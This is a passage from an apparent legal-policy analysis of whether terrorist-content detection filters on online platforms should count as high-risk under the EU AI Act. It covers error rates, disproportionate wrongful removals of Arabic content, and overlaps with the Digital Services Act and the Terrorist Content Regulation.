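| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one wrong flag per 10,000 lawful posts, about half of the flags are wrong, because lawful posts outnumber terrorist ones by almost 10,000 to one. Most flags are right only if the false positive rate is below the share of posts that are terrorist content multiplied by the share of those that the detector catches. Here that product is 0.01% × 95%, or 0.0095%.

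According to a leaked Facebook figure, 77% of Arabic-language removals for promoting terrorism were wrong. This is a share of the posts removed, not of all lawful Arabic posts. As the middle row shows, a system could have produced that result while judging 99.97% of lawful posts correctly, if terrorist content was as rare in Arabic posts as in this example. The real share of terrorist content is unknown, and the leaked figure concerns removals rather than flags.

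The share of flags that are correct is also a poor measure of harm, because it changes with the amount of terrorist content. *Beyond the pale* (2026) estimated that at least one in 2,000 documents in a sample of AI training text was extremist, but warns that the estimate is uncertain. If terrorist posts were that common on the platform, there would be 5,000 a day. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the share of correct flags would rise from 1.9% to 8.7%. The detector would look more than four times as good, but it would still flag about 50,000 lawful posts a day.

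#### From flags to removals

A flag does harm only when a person or a program acts on it. Suppose moderators check all 50,000 wrong flags and mistakenly uphold a tenth of them. The platform then removes 5,000 lawful posts a day. If a tenth of the people who posted them appeal and half of those appeals succeed, 250 posts return and 4,750 stay down. These rates are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse. The example shows that the quality of review can matter as much as the quality of the classifier, and that appeals restore few posts if few people use them.

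If the platform instead lets the detector delete posts automatically, all 50,000 are deleted before anyone has looked at them. With such an inaccurate tool, a sensible platform would raise the cut-off score for automatic deletion, so the 0.5% rate is more plausible for a tool that selects posts for review. Automatic deletion should require a rate of 0.01% or lower.

#### One post or a year of posts

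Gasiola and colleagues point out that a system can seem safe or dangerous depending on which event's probability is measured. It may be very unlikely to cause harm in any one interaction but likely to cause harm at least once in a year.

For someone who posts once a day, a false positive rate of 0.5% means an 84% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year. At 0.01%, the chance is 3.6%. Both figures assume that errors are random, which they are not. Someone who reports on Syria in a dialect that the classifier handles badly may trigger a terrorism filter every week, while most people post about holidays and football and may never trigger it. An average therefore understates the risk for the people most likely to be harmed.

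### Who bears the errors

According to FRA, Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of having their content wrongly removed. Its interviewees gave several reasons. Arabic's many dialects may use the same word differently, and classifiers have had less training data for some of them. Platforms also rely on national and international lists of dangerous organisations, which consist mostly of jihadist groups. Refugees from Afghanistan or Syria can hardly discuss their home countries without naming groups on those lists.

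Words with several meanings also lead to mistakes. In May 2021, Facebook wrongly deleted posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque because its parent company, Meta, had put #AlAqsa on a block list. The hashtag resembled the name of a terrorist organisation, the Al-Aqsa Brigade. The review that Meta commissioned also found that the company had removed too much Arabic content and relatively little Hebrew content during that month's crisis in Israel and Palestine. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, later found Meta's treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed*, "martyr", too broad. These cases all concern Meta, partly because the board's work makes it easier to study than its competitors. Interviewees with experience in moderation told FRA that other platforms had similar problems with Arabic dialects.

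A low overall error rate can hide this kind of harm. Suppose that 1% of a platform's 10 million daily posts are in a dialect for which the false positive rate is 1%, and that the rate for all other posts is 0.01%. The detector wrongly flags about 1,000 posts in the dialect and about 990 other posts. Speakers of the dialect receive about half of the wrong flags although they write only 1% of the posts, yet the overall false positive rate is only 0.02%.

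The harm also affects people whose posts stay online. Experts told FRA that members of migrant communities had avoided certain subjects, changed their wording or withdrawn from activism because they feared looking like supporters of terrorism. FRA acknowledges that this chilling effect is hard to measure. The evidence is second-hand, and people may fear the police more than the detection systems. But if the effect is real, counting wrongful removals understates the harm, because the count omits posts that people were too afraid to write.

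FRA's interviewees said that platforms often paid little attention to right-wing terrorist content, and some linked this to the growing political acceptance of far-right views and to American attitudes to free speech. European authorities regard jihadism as a key threat, so a higher number of jihadist removals does not by itself prove discrimination. Different treatment of similar posts would be better evidence, but the study did not measure that. Still, a platform that tolerates calls for violence from one movement while deleting news about another serves both security and free expression poorly.

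### Harm from content that detectors miss

The worst consequence of a detector's failure is that someone dies. FRA notes that the Christchurch attack has inspired numerous later attackers. No one can say whether any of the copies that got past Facebook's filter led to another attack, but a death is more severe than any harm from a wrongly deleted post.

How much terrorist content the filters miss is largely unknown. Facebook's figure of roughly 98% is the share of removed material that its tools found before users reported it, so it leaves out material that nobody found. In the hate speech study by Tonneau and colleagues, 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later, and violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. Twitter probably took terrorism more seriously, so that figure shows how much platforms can miss but is not an estimate for terrorist content.

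Because of weak classifiers, Arabic speakers may lose lawful posts to a terrorism filter and also see more abuse than other users. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators first checked the tweets that a hate speech classifier scored highest. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, the system would have prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hate in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic.

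It is debatable whether missed content counts as a risk that the detector "poses". One argument is that it does not, because a filter that catches 95% of propaganda leaves people safer than no filter, and the danger comes from whoever made the propaganda. The opposing argument is that Annex III already covers systems that are dangerous mainly because they can fail to protect people, such as safety components in gas and water networks. A platform that relies on its filter may also employ fewer moderators, so a fault could leave users worse off than they would have been without automation.

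The opposing argument is sound for platforms that have replaced people with software, but not for the many services that barely look for terrorist content. Macdonald and colleagues report that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found such content on 187 platforms between November 2020 and January 2023, and that 78 of these were small or very small. The organisation concentrated on smaller platforms, so the proportion is not representative. High-risk duties apply only to services that use a detector, so a small forum could decide to go without one to avoid them.

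### The filter compared with credit scoring

The adopted Act lists credit scoring as high-risk because it determines people's access to money and essential services (Recital 58). The table compares credit scoring with a platform filter on the criteria that do not concern existing law.

| Criterion | Platform filter | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | Nearly every public post on a large platform | Most people who apply for a loan |
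| Usual result of an error | One post disappears | A loan is refused or costs more |
| Serious result of an error | A closed account, lost evidence or a visit from the police | No mortgage, or no contract for electricity or a phone |
| Dependence on the outcome | Users cannot opt out, and rival platforms may lack their audience | Applicants cannot opt out, and rival lenders may use the same data |
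| Imbalance of power | The platform writes the rules, applies them and hears the first complaint | The lender knows how it calculated the score; the applicant often does not |
| Reversibility | The platform can restore a post, but not the attention it lost | The lender can correct a score, but the house may have gone to someone else |

Scale is the strongest argument for treating the two alike. A large platform makes more decisions in a day than a bank makes in years, and one bad update can affect users throughout the EU at once. If one company wrongly adds a news photograph to a shared hash database, others may block it too, and some of FRA's interviewees worried that nobody would be accountable for such a mistake.

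The usual error, however, is less severe than a wrong credit score, since most people would rather have a post deleted than be refused a mortgage. The harm is more serious when a terrorism flag leads the platform to close an account, and more serious still if the platform reports the user to the police, whereas a wrong credit score seldom leads to an arrest. Account closures and police reports are surely much rarer than deleted posts, but nobody has published reliable figures on how often they follow from a mistake.

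Users also have less choice than the number of social networks suggests, because a journalist who moves to another site may lose readers. The imbalance of power and knowledge between platform and user is about as large as that between bank and borrower in credit scoring. FRA found that some users never receive a proper explanation for a removal. An author may not notice that a post has dropped out of search results, whereas a borrower knows that the bank has refused the loan.

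Restoring a post is technically trivial, but how much of the harm this reverses depends on the post. FRA reports that users have little incentive to challenge removals, because posts about current events soon lose their relevance. A call to attend a demonstration is worthless if it is restored the day after the event, whereas a holiday photograph loses almost nothing. Removed evidence of war crimes falls between the two. It keeps its value for years if the platform has preserved it, and the Terrorist Content Regulation now generally requires platforms to preserve removed content for six months, a protection the Syrian activists did not have.

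The criterion on past harm is harder to apply. In the 2021 proposal it referred to reports or allegations submitted to national authorities, but most of the evidence about filters comes from leaks, interviews and reviews commissioned by companies. The criterion in the adopted Act also covers other kinds of report, so FRA's findings clearly count, although they lack the error rates needed for a precise comparison.

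The result depends on how one weighs many small harms against fewer large ones. If total expected harm is what matters, a large platform's filter plausibly does as much harm as a credit-scoring system. If severity matters most, a filter that only removes single posts probably does too little harm to match the listed uses, but one that also leads to closed accounts and police reports probably does enough. The European Commission says it has "a certain margin" of discretion in applying the criteria, and either conclusion about the simpler filter would fall within it. The unequal effect on Muslims and Arabic speakers somewhat favours listing, particularly under the adopted text, which makes such effects a criterion.

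### Why equal harm would not be enough

Under the first condition of Article 7, the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas, and content moderation is not one of them. It therefore could not list platform filters even if they met the second condition by doing more harm than a listed use such as credit scoring.

The Commission could try to fit the filter into an existing area. Article 7 requires only that a new use belong to an area, not that it resemble a use already listed there, so the headings matter more here than they do in classifying a system. Area 5 is the best candidate. If a major social network is an "essential private service", a tool that selects accounts to close arguably controls access to it. The argument is weaker for a filter that deletes a post and leaves the account open.

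The European Commission has sometimes interpreted the headings broadly. In its 2026 review, it placed political disinformation campaigns under justice and democratic processes, and suggested that debt collection might belong either there or under essential services. Listing social media filters on the ground that they control access to essential services would require an even broader interpretation. The EU treaties do not allow the Commission to change the essential elements of a law by delegated act, and a platform could argue in court that regulating moderation for the first time would change them.

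Police tools do not face this obstacle, because they plainly belong to the area of law enforcement. The Commission could therefore add police content searches to the list if the harm were great enough. Its reason for leaving out traffic cameras would not apply, since terrorist offences are among the most serious crimes. Article 7 thus lets the Commission add a tool that police use to scan a few thousand posts, but on the more natural reading it does not let the Commission add one that a platform uses to scan billions.

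### The Commission's first annual review

Article 112 of the adopted Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether Annex III needs new uses. The Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026, drawing on the views of the member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents. Many member states saw no need to change the list, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it was too early for changes because the rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply.

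The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil-society organisations. Around 20% of respondents wanted to add or extend uses, or asked whether the annex needed new areas. The remaining 80% includes respondents who left the question blank, whom the European Commission counted as satisfied with the list.

For evidence of actual harm, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD had recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Nearly half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, and a third of those, roughly a tenth of the total, appeared to concern the high-risk areas. Many of these matched uses already on the list, such as facial recognition of suspects and software that flags people on housing benefits for fraud.

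The European Commission did not add any uses, but it marked several for further monitoring:

- chatbots that offer companionship or mental-health support;
- systems that help authorities decide on licences, for example for firearms or explosives;
- systems that screen tenants, or decide who can have a phone or utility contract;
- types of insurance other than life and health;
- decisions in emergencies, such as evacuations and lockdowns;
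- debt collection;
- a wider range of systems in critical infrastructure;
- political disinformation.

None of the proposals covered content moderation. The closest one concerned systems that online services use to give public-interest broadcasters suitable visibility, and the European Commission concluded that these posed less risk than the uses already listed. That conclusion has little bearing on terrorism filters, because ranking a broadcaster too low does less harm than deleting its report or closing its account.

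The absence of moderation from the list is weak evidence that filters are safe. The OECD's database relies mostly on media coverage, and newspapers rarely report the deletion of one person's post. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car appears in such a database within days, while 5,000 wrongful removals spread over as many users may never appear. The European Commission warns that the database is incomplete and unverified. The Commission also sorted incidents by the areas already on the list, which made it harder to identify harms outside those areas as candidates for inclusion.

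The review could not have recommended a new area, since the Commission treated the areas as outside the review's scope. Article 112 gives the Commission until 2 August 2028 to examine them. Even if it then favours adding an area for content moderation, it can only propose an amendment to the Act, which Parliament and the Council would have to adopt.

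## Whether other EU law already controls the risk

Article 7 of the 2021 proposal requires the Commission, before adding a use to Annex III, to consider how far existing EU law offers "effective" measures to prevent the risk or give redress. This criterion supports an argument against adding platform filters, because EU law already requires platforms to supervise automated tools, report their errors, explain removals and hear appeals. On this view, a high-risk label would make companies do much the same work twice, for two sets of supervisors.

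The argument that other EU law already controls the risk is stronger today than in April 2021. The Terrorist Content Regulation was then days from adoption, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, was still a proposal and did not fully apply until February 2024.

### The proposal's clause on platform liability

The 2021 proposal did not settle whether other EU law already controls the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, includes Article 2(5), which leaves the existing liability rules for online intermediaries unaffected. Those rules came from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the Digital Services Act was due to replace them. The rules protect a hosting service from liability for a user's illegal upload if the service does not know about it and acts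 quickly once it does. They also forbid member states from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads.

If legislators had listed platform filters as high-risk and a platform had trained its filter on poor data, the authorities could have fined it for the data. Under Article 2(5), however, the breach would not by itself have made the platform liable for every propaganda video the filter missed. The article does not exempt moderation tools from the high-risk duties or give platform law priority over them.

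The adopted AI Act keeps the clause, and its recital 118 gives the duplication argument some support. Under the recital, a very large platform that builds an AI system or model into its service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if it complies with the Digital Services Act's risk rules. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

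### Preventive measures under the Terrorist Content Regulation

Article 5 of the Terrorist Content Regulation (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) comes closest to regulating detectors directly. It applies once an authority has declared a service "exposed" to terrorist content. The service must then take measures that are effective, non-discriminatory and proportionate to its size, means and level of exposure. It can hire moderators, make it easier for users to report posts, or use technical tools. If it uses technical tools, it must prevent wrongful removals, "in particular through human oversight and verification". It must report on its measures within three months and then every year. The authority can demand better results but cannot require the service to use a particular tool.

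The "verification" required by Article 5 of the Terrorist Content Regulation arguably goes further than Article 14 of the AI proposal, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but not that they check its individual decisions. However, Article 5 covers only services that an authority has declared exposed to terrorist content, so other platforms that filter under their own terms do not have to provide these safeguards. The complaint procedure in Article 10 requires an answer within two weeks, but it too is limited to removals that result from Article 5 measures.

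The reporting duty in Article 7 is broader and applies to any service that acted against terrorist content during the year. The service must publish a report on its methods, including automated tools that stop removed material from reappearing. The report must also give the number of complaints and the number of posts restored after them, but it does not have to include an error rate.

### Automated moderation under the Digital Services Act

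The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers filters on all hosting services, exposed or not, and applies whether the filter enforces the law or the company's own terms. Its duties increase with size:

- Every hosting service must describe its automated moderation in its terms and conditions and apply those terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights. If it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to disclose whether software found the post or made the decision, and how the user can contest it.
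- Services above the "small enterprise" threshold must also publish a yearly report with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". (A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.) Platforms above the threshold must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision.
- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their service every year, including risks to free expression and from their moderation systems. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent yearly audit.

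Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and a platform may not leave those decisions entirely to software. The rule does not cover the original removal, so a filter may still delete a post without human review. A user who loses the appeal can turn to a certified dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing.

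The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by language, but only for the official languages of the member states, which do not include Arabic. A platform can therefore comply fully without revealing how its terrorism filter performs in Arabic, the language with the best-documented errors.

### The data protection rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on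 sensitive data.

Deleting one holiday video is probably not significant enough for Article 22, but closing an account from which a journalist earns a living may well be. It is less clear whether the article applies when a moderator approves the software's suggestion after a few seconds. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a detector's score that moderators almost always accept, though the court has not ruled on moderation.

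Article 22 is a useful backstop because it applies to small forums as well as large networks. But it protects individuals after a decision and does not require anyone to measure how often a filter is wrong.

### Overlaps and gaps

The next table compares the 2021 high-risk requirements with existing platform law. "Largest platforms" are those above the 45-million-user threshold.

| Subject | Terrorist Content Regulation | Digital Services Act | What high-risk status would add for a filter |
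|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Exposed services take proportionate measures and report on them | Largest platforms assess and reduce risks every year | The same duty for vendors and for all other platforms that build filters |
| Testing before release | No specific rule | Largest platforms assess risks before launching critical functions | Tests against thresholds chosen in advance |
| Training data | No rule | No rule | Standards for relevance, coverage and errors |
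| Accuracy figures | No error rate required | Yearly figures, except from small firms | Figures for buyers before they use the filter, including for relevant groups |
| Human oversight | Oversight and verification at exposed services | Staff supervise appeals on all but small platforms | Controls built into every filter, and people to use them |
| Records | Removed content kept for six months, mainly after orders or Article 5 measures | Largest platforms keep risk assessment documents for three years | A technical file and automatic logs |
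| Outside checks | Authority reviews exposed services' measures | Yearly independent audit of largest platforms | Inspections, but no outside assessment before launch |
| Explanation and appeal | Complaints at exposed services | Statement of reasons from all hosts; appeals on all but small platforms | Nothing |
| Vendors that host no content | No rule | No rule | All the provider's duties |

For the largest platforms, the Digital Services Act is stricter than the proposed high-risk rules in two ways. It requires an independent audit of their compliance every year, while the 2021 AI Act proposal would have let them assess their own filters. It also lets users appeal when a platform removes their posts, while the proposal gave people affected by a high-risk system no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The adopted AI Act added a right to complain to the authorities and a right to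 an explanation of certain decisions, but someone who wants a deleted post restored would usually still have a better chance under the Digital Services Act.

#### Testing and training data

The Digital Services Act's rule on new functions is the nearest equivalent to a test before release. It requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they launch anything likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The rule would probably cover a completely new terrorism classifier but not a weekly retraining, even though retraining can change which posts are removed. The Act also does not require platforms to set a maximum error rate beforehand and hold back any version that exceeds it.

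A risk assessment, which must consider differences between regions and languages, could reveal poor training data. An auditor might then ask why a classifier had so few examples in a certain dialect, but would have no legal standard for how many are enough. Experts from civil society and universities told FRA that they wanted more openness about tools' accuracy and the data behind them. An official similarly complained that authorities cannot know how much legitimate content the companies remove.

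#### Vendors and small hosts

A company that sells a classifier but hosts no content is outside both platform laws. Its customers can ask for test results in the contract. A large network has the bargaining power to get them, but a forum with eight employees probably does not.

If the same classifier wrongly deletes a journalist's report on an attack from both a very large network and this forum, the network must explain the removal, offer an appeal supervised by staff, publish accuracy figures and submit to an audit. The forum must also explain the removal, but it need not offer her an appeal unless an authority has declared it exposed to terrorist content or the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies. She could still sue, but few people would accept the cost for one post. Neither the forum nor the vendor has to find out how often the classifier makes this mistake.

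Most filtering probably takes place on services that already have the strictest duties under other EU law, so classifying these systems as high-risk would duplicate existing controls for most removals. It would still add protection for the services that are least able to judge the tools they buy.

#### Detectors run by public authorities

Platform law also does little to control detectors that public bodies use to search for terrorist content. This could matter in the Netherlands, where the authority for terrorist content, the ATKM, is an independent regulator and explicitly not a law enforcement body. The *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre (WODC), reports that ATKM specialists still find content by hand and recommends that the government fund automated tools.

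A detector run by the ATKM, the Dutch authority for online terrorist content, would probably fall outside the law enforcement entries in Annex III because of the ATKM's status. The oversight rules in Article 5 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation would not apply either, since they bind hosting services. At present, several ATKM reviewers normally assess each item, which is a strong safeguard. About three-quarters of the items its staff flag never lead to a removal order, because they fall into a grey area or have already gone offline. An automated tool would send the reviewers many more doubtful items, and no platform law would require the ATKM to measure the tool's errors.

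### How the safeguards work in practice

#### When a service counts as exposed

The protections in Article 5 apply only if an authority declares a service exposed to terrorist content, which authorities rarely do. The regulation mentions two final removal orders in 12 months only as an example of a reason for that decision. Some officials told FRA that they would rely mainly on that number, while others would look for a systemic problem. Most of the officials responsible wanted clearer guidance. One objected that a company with two orders could be treated the same as one with hundreds. A very large platform will almost inevitably host some terrorist content, so two orders are weak evidence of how well it protects its users.

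This uncertainty seems to have had practical effects in the Netherlands. The ATKM issued about 330 removal orders in 2024 and 2025, around a fifth of the EU total, but by June 2026 it had not declared any service exposed. WODC calls this a missed opportunity and blames the lack of a clear framework for using the power. As a result, the duty to provide human oversight and verification, which seems closest to a high-risk requirement, has hardly come into use.

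#### Pressure to use intrusive tools

FRA found that the prospect of an exposure decision can still lead platforms to remove too much in advance to avoid the designation. Once a service is designated as exposed, it has to show results, but the regulation's open-ended list of measures gives it little guidance on how. Experts expected this to add to the pressure to automate, and some thought a service could hardly achieve the expected results without scanning everything.

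Authorities are supposed to check that a service's measures respect users' rights. Some officials told FRA this would be integral to their assessment. Others thought national law did not give them this task, or doubted they had the training to recognise discrimination.

Platforms face some legal risk if they remove too much lawful content, because member states must provide penalties for breaches of Article 5, including its safeguards, and the Digital Services Act requires all hosts to consider users' rights. But one expert's claim that there is "no legal risk for platforms if they over-censor", though too strong, probably describes the incentives fairly well. An authority can easily prove that a company missed a one-hour deadline, whereas proving that a filter removes too many lawful posts requires data that the company holds.

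#### Complaints and remedies

FRA's interviewees described several ways appeals fail. At some companies, the person who removed the post also decides the complaint. At others, the tool that flagged the post reviews it again, using the same training data and presumably making the same mistakes. Some companies keep an appeal in the queue for a limited time, such as 48 hours, then close it without restoring the post. Users who have lost their whole account may find it hard to submit an appeal.

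Several of these practices would break existing rules. The Digital Services Act prohibits fully automated appeals on all but small platforms. Article 10(2) of the Terrorist Content Regulation requires the service to tell the user the outcome of a complaint within two weeks, although FRA states that the Regulation sets no specific deadline. The interviews took place less than a year after the Digital Services Act became fully applicable, so some companies may have improved since.

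Public reports do not show whether other EU laws have controlled the risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that companies' reports under the Terrorist Content Regulation often do not separate terrorism from broader categories such as violent content, and do not break results down by region or language. Some companies publish no report, and others show theirs only to their own users.

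People have used court remedies even less. At the time of FRA's research, nobody had challenged a removal order in court, and by June 2026 the ATKM had received no objections or appeals. The orders may have been correct, and WODC found no sign that the ATKM systematically removed lawful content. But users may also have been unaware of their rights or thought a case was not worth the trouble. Either way, the Dutch finding concerns orders that specialists prepare by hand, so it is not evidence that platform filters are accurate.

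#### Official evaluations and enforcement

The Commission had to evaluate the Terrorist Content Regulation by June 2024. The evaluation, COM(2026) 643, is dated 26 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports that the evaluation counted more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026 and almost 190,000 referrals. That is about 56 referrals per order. Referrals lack the safeguards that orders have, such as review by an authority in the company's home country.

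The European Commission has begun to address appeals in its enforcement of the Digital Services Act. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users properly explain or support their appeals. Meta later offered changes to its reporting and complaint systems, and the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it had made them binding.

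The Commission and national regulators have also published a first report on recurring risks at the largest platforms. The Commission judged the platforms' handling of these risks generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. The report relied on independent research and on data from the platforms, which have an interest in that conclusion. In December 2026, the Commission asked for evidence for a wider evaluation of the Act. The evaluation will cover complaints, dispute bodies and the Act's relationship with other EU laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

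### Enforcement or another law

Defenders of the existing system can accept most of this evidence and still oppose a high-risk label. A company that lets software decide appeals is already breaking the law, and a second prohibition would not make it comply. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, as much as the highest fine in the 2021 AI proposal. It also charges these platforms an annual fee to pay for supervision, whereas the authorities under the AI proposal would have had few staff and many other products to inspect. FRA's 12 recommendations include clearer definitions, guidance on preventive measures, more detailed reporting and better remedies. None calls for a high-risk label, although FRA was asked to examine the Terrorist Content Regulation, not the AI Act.

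This reply is convincing for complaints, because rules already exist and a high-risk label would have added nothing in 2021. It fails where there is no rule to enforce. The Digital Services Act does not require vendors to test their classifiers on Arabic dialects, or platforms to publish error rates for languages the Act leaves out, so fines under it cannot make them do so. Under Article 7 of the AI Act proposal, it also matters whether existing measures are "effective", so a safeguard that authorities almost never use should count for less.

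Legislators could close several of these gaps without changing the AI Act. They could require accuracy figures for every widely used language, and extend the oversight rules in Article 5 to all services that filter for terrorist content. Either change would cost the largest platforms less than meeting all the requirements for high-risk systems.

Platform law regulates companies that carry other people's content, so it is harder to apply to vendors of detection software. A rule that hosts may use only properly tested detectors would put indirect pressure on vendors, but a forum with eight employees would still have to judge whether the tests were adequate. The AI proposal divided duties between provider and user, and would have placed that burden on the company that built the classifier.

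## The dispute over the proposal's scope and the law that resulted

Legislators could have put that burden on vendors by adding moderation tools to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but they did not. While revising the proposal between April 2021 and the AI Act's adoption in 2024, they added other uses to the list, including some in life insurance and exam supervision.

### Who wanted a longer or a shorter list

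The EU's data protection authorities objected to the closed list in a joint opinion of June 2021, warning that it would miss some very risky uses, such as setting insurance premiums. In November 2021, more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, called for a law that the EU could extend to new areas as new harms appeared.

Business critics mostly argued about cost. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, estimated it at €400,000 for one high-risk product, a figure that was disputed. The Council removed crime analytics and deepfake detection from the list of high-risk police uses.

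Most of the pressure in Parliament was to lengthen the list of high-risk uses. In May 2022, the two members in charge of the bill, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, presented a draft that added to the list, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. The Culture and Education Committee followed in June. Its rapporteur, Marcel Kolaja of the Greens, mainly wanted to extend the list in education, media and culture, according to his opinion, published by the European Parliament (2022). The committee adopted his text by 24 votes to none, according to Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence* (2022).

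The Culture Committee treated content moderation as a matter of transparency. IEU Monitoring (2022) reports that the committee wanted platforms to tell users "in a timely, clear and visible manner" which parameters they used to moderate content. It applied the high-risk label instead to software that monitors students for cheating during exams.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament's official summary lists these additions to the high-risk category:

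- safety components of critical digital infrastructure, alongside utilities;
- systems that assess what level of education suits a person;
- systems that detect cheating in exams;
- decisions on eligibility for health and life insurance;
- systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls;
- systems that detect or identify people in border control;
- systems meant to influence elections or voting;
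- recommender systems on major social media platforms.

The adopted Act contains some version of every item except the last.

None of these accounts mentions a proposal to list content moderation or terrorist-content detection. Someone may still have made one, since members tabled a very large number of amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Dace MELBĀRDE related to 2021/0106(COD)* counts 52 by one member of the Culture Committee alone. But any such proposal did not get into Parliament's position.

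### Harms that a closed list misses

The argument against a closed list is that a use can do serious damage for years before legislators notice it. The Commission left out insurance in 2021, for example. The data protection authorities pointed out the omission that June, and the adopted Act includes life and health insurance. The Commission could also have overlooked platform filters, since it missed an industry that prices millions of policies.

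Defenders of the list can reply that this example shows the process working, since critics found a gap and legislators closed it. A general clause covering any AI system with serious effects on fundamental rights would also have deprived companies of the legal certainty a list gives them.

The reply holds only if someone points out the omission. Insurance customers have consumer organisations and regulators to speak for them. But wrongful removals are spread over many users, most of whom lose a single post, and the people hit hardest, such as speakers of Arabic dialects, have less influence in Brussels. Legislators compiling a list are therefore likely to miss the harm from filters, even if they act in good faith.

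EDRi and its allies suggested keeping the list but allowing new areas to be added, a compromise between a closed list and a general clause. This would have removed what now prevents the Commission from listing platform filters, and companies could still have looked up whether the law covered them. It might have run into the treaty limits on delegated acts, because the choice of areas is arguably an essential element of the law. Requiring the Commission to review the areas every two years and propose changes would have avoided that problem but been slower.

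### Small firms and slower removal

A longer list of high-risk systems could also make it harder to remove propaganda. Small vendors would face costs that large platforms can afford, and some small hosts might give up detection. A vendor that had trained a classifier to recognise a new group's slogans would have to test and document it before release, while the propaganda continued to spread.

How much harm a delay causes depends on what the platform uses in the meantime. The platform in the earlier example has 10 million posts a day, of which 1,000 are terrorist content. If its current classifier catches 90% of them and a new version would catch 95%, a two-week delay for testing would leave 700 more terrorist posts undetected. But if the new version also has a fault that raises the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, releasing it untested would cause about 14,000 extra wrong flags over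 the same two weeks. These figures are invented, but they show that a faster release is not necessarily safer. Someone who thinks one missed attack video is worse than 20 wrong flags would still release the new version at once.

Listing terrorist-content filters as high-risk would not have forced platforms to switch them off when the duties began, because both the proposal and the adopted Act generally exempt systems already in use until their design changes significantly. But filters need frequent updates, so many would probably have lost this exemption fairly soon.

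The complaint about small firms is more convincing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time, and that rules that are hard to apply do little for fundamental rights. In content moderation, this could leave a few large vendors supplying everyone, and a single faulty classifier could then remove the same posts from hundreds of sites.

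The 2026 amendment reduced the burden somewhat by extending a simplified form of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. It also gave some of the other concessions to slightly larger companies (small mid-caps). Legislators could have listed terrorist-content filters as high-risk and given small vendors similar relief from the start. Test data would still have been expensive, but a vendor that cannot afford to measure how often its classifier is wrong is a doubtful supplier anyway.

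### Whether certification would legitimise automated censorship

People who oppose automatic filtering altogether might prefer to keep filters off the high-risk list. If filters were listed, a platform could answer complaints by pointing to its filter's CE marking, which it would have awarded itself under the 2021 proposal, and moderators might trust the tool more than they should.

Governments might also be tempted to make filters compulsory. The Terrorist Content Regulation does not let authorities require automated tools, and one of the best arguments for that rule is that the tools make too many mistakes. If the EU had an official procedure for declaring a filter compliant, a minister could call that argument outdated.

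A similar debate concerns police AI. Listing a practice as high-risk implies that the police may use it under certain conditions, so critics who considered some practices unacceptable wanted them banned. Parliament's 2023 position moved several of these practices, including much predictive policing, into the prohibited category. But few people want to prohibit terrorism filters, since large platforms depend on them, so the realistic alternative to regulating a filter is usually leaving it unregulated rather than banning it.

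Filters have remained acceptable to legislators even though they are not on the high-risk list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It mentions "content classification and filtering mechanisms" among the safeguards that providers of image generators could use. These filters check what a model produces rather than what users upload, but the EU was willing to rely on them without setting quality rules for them.

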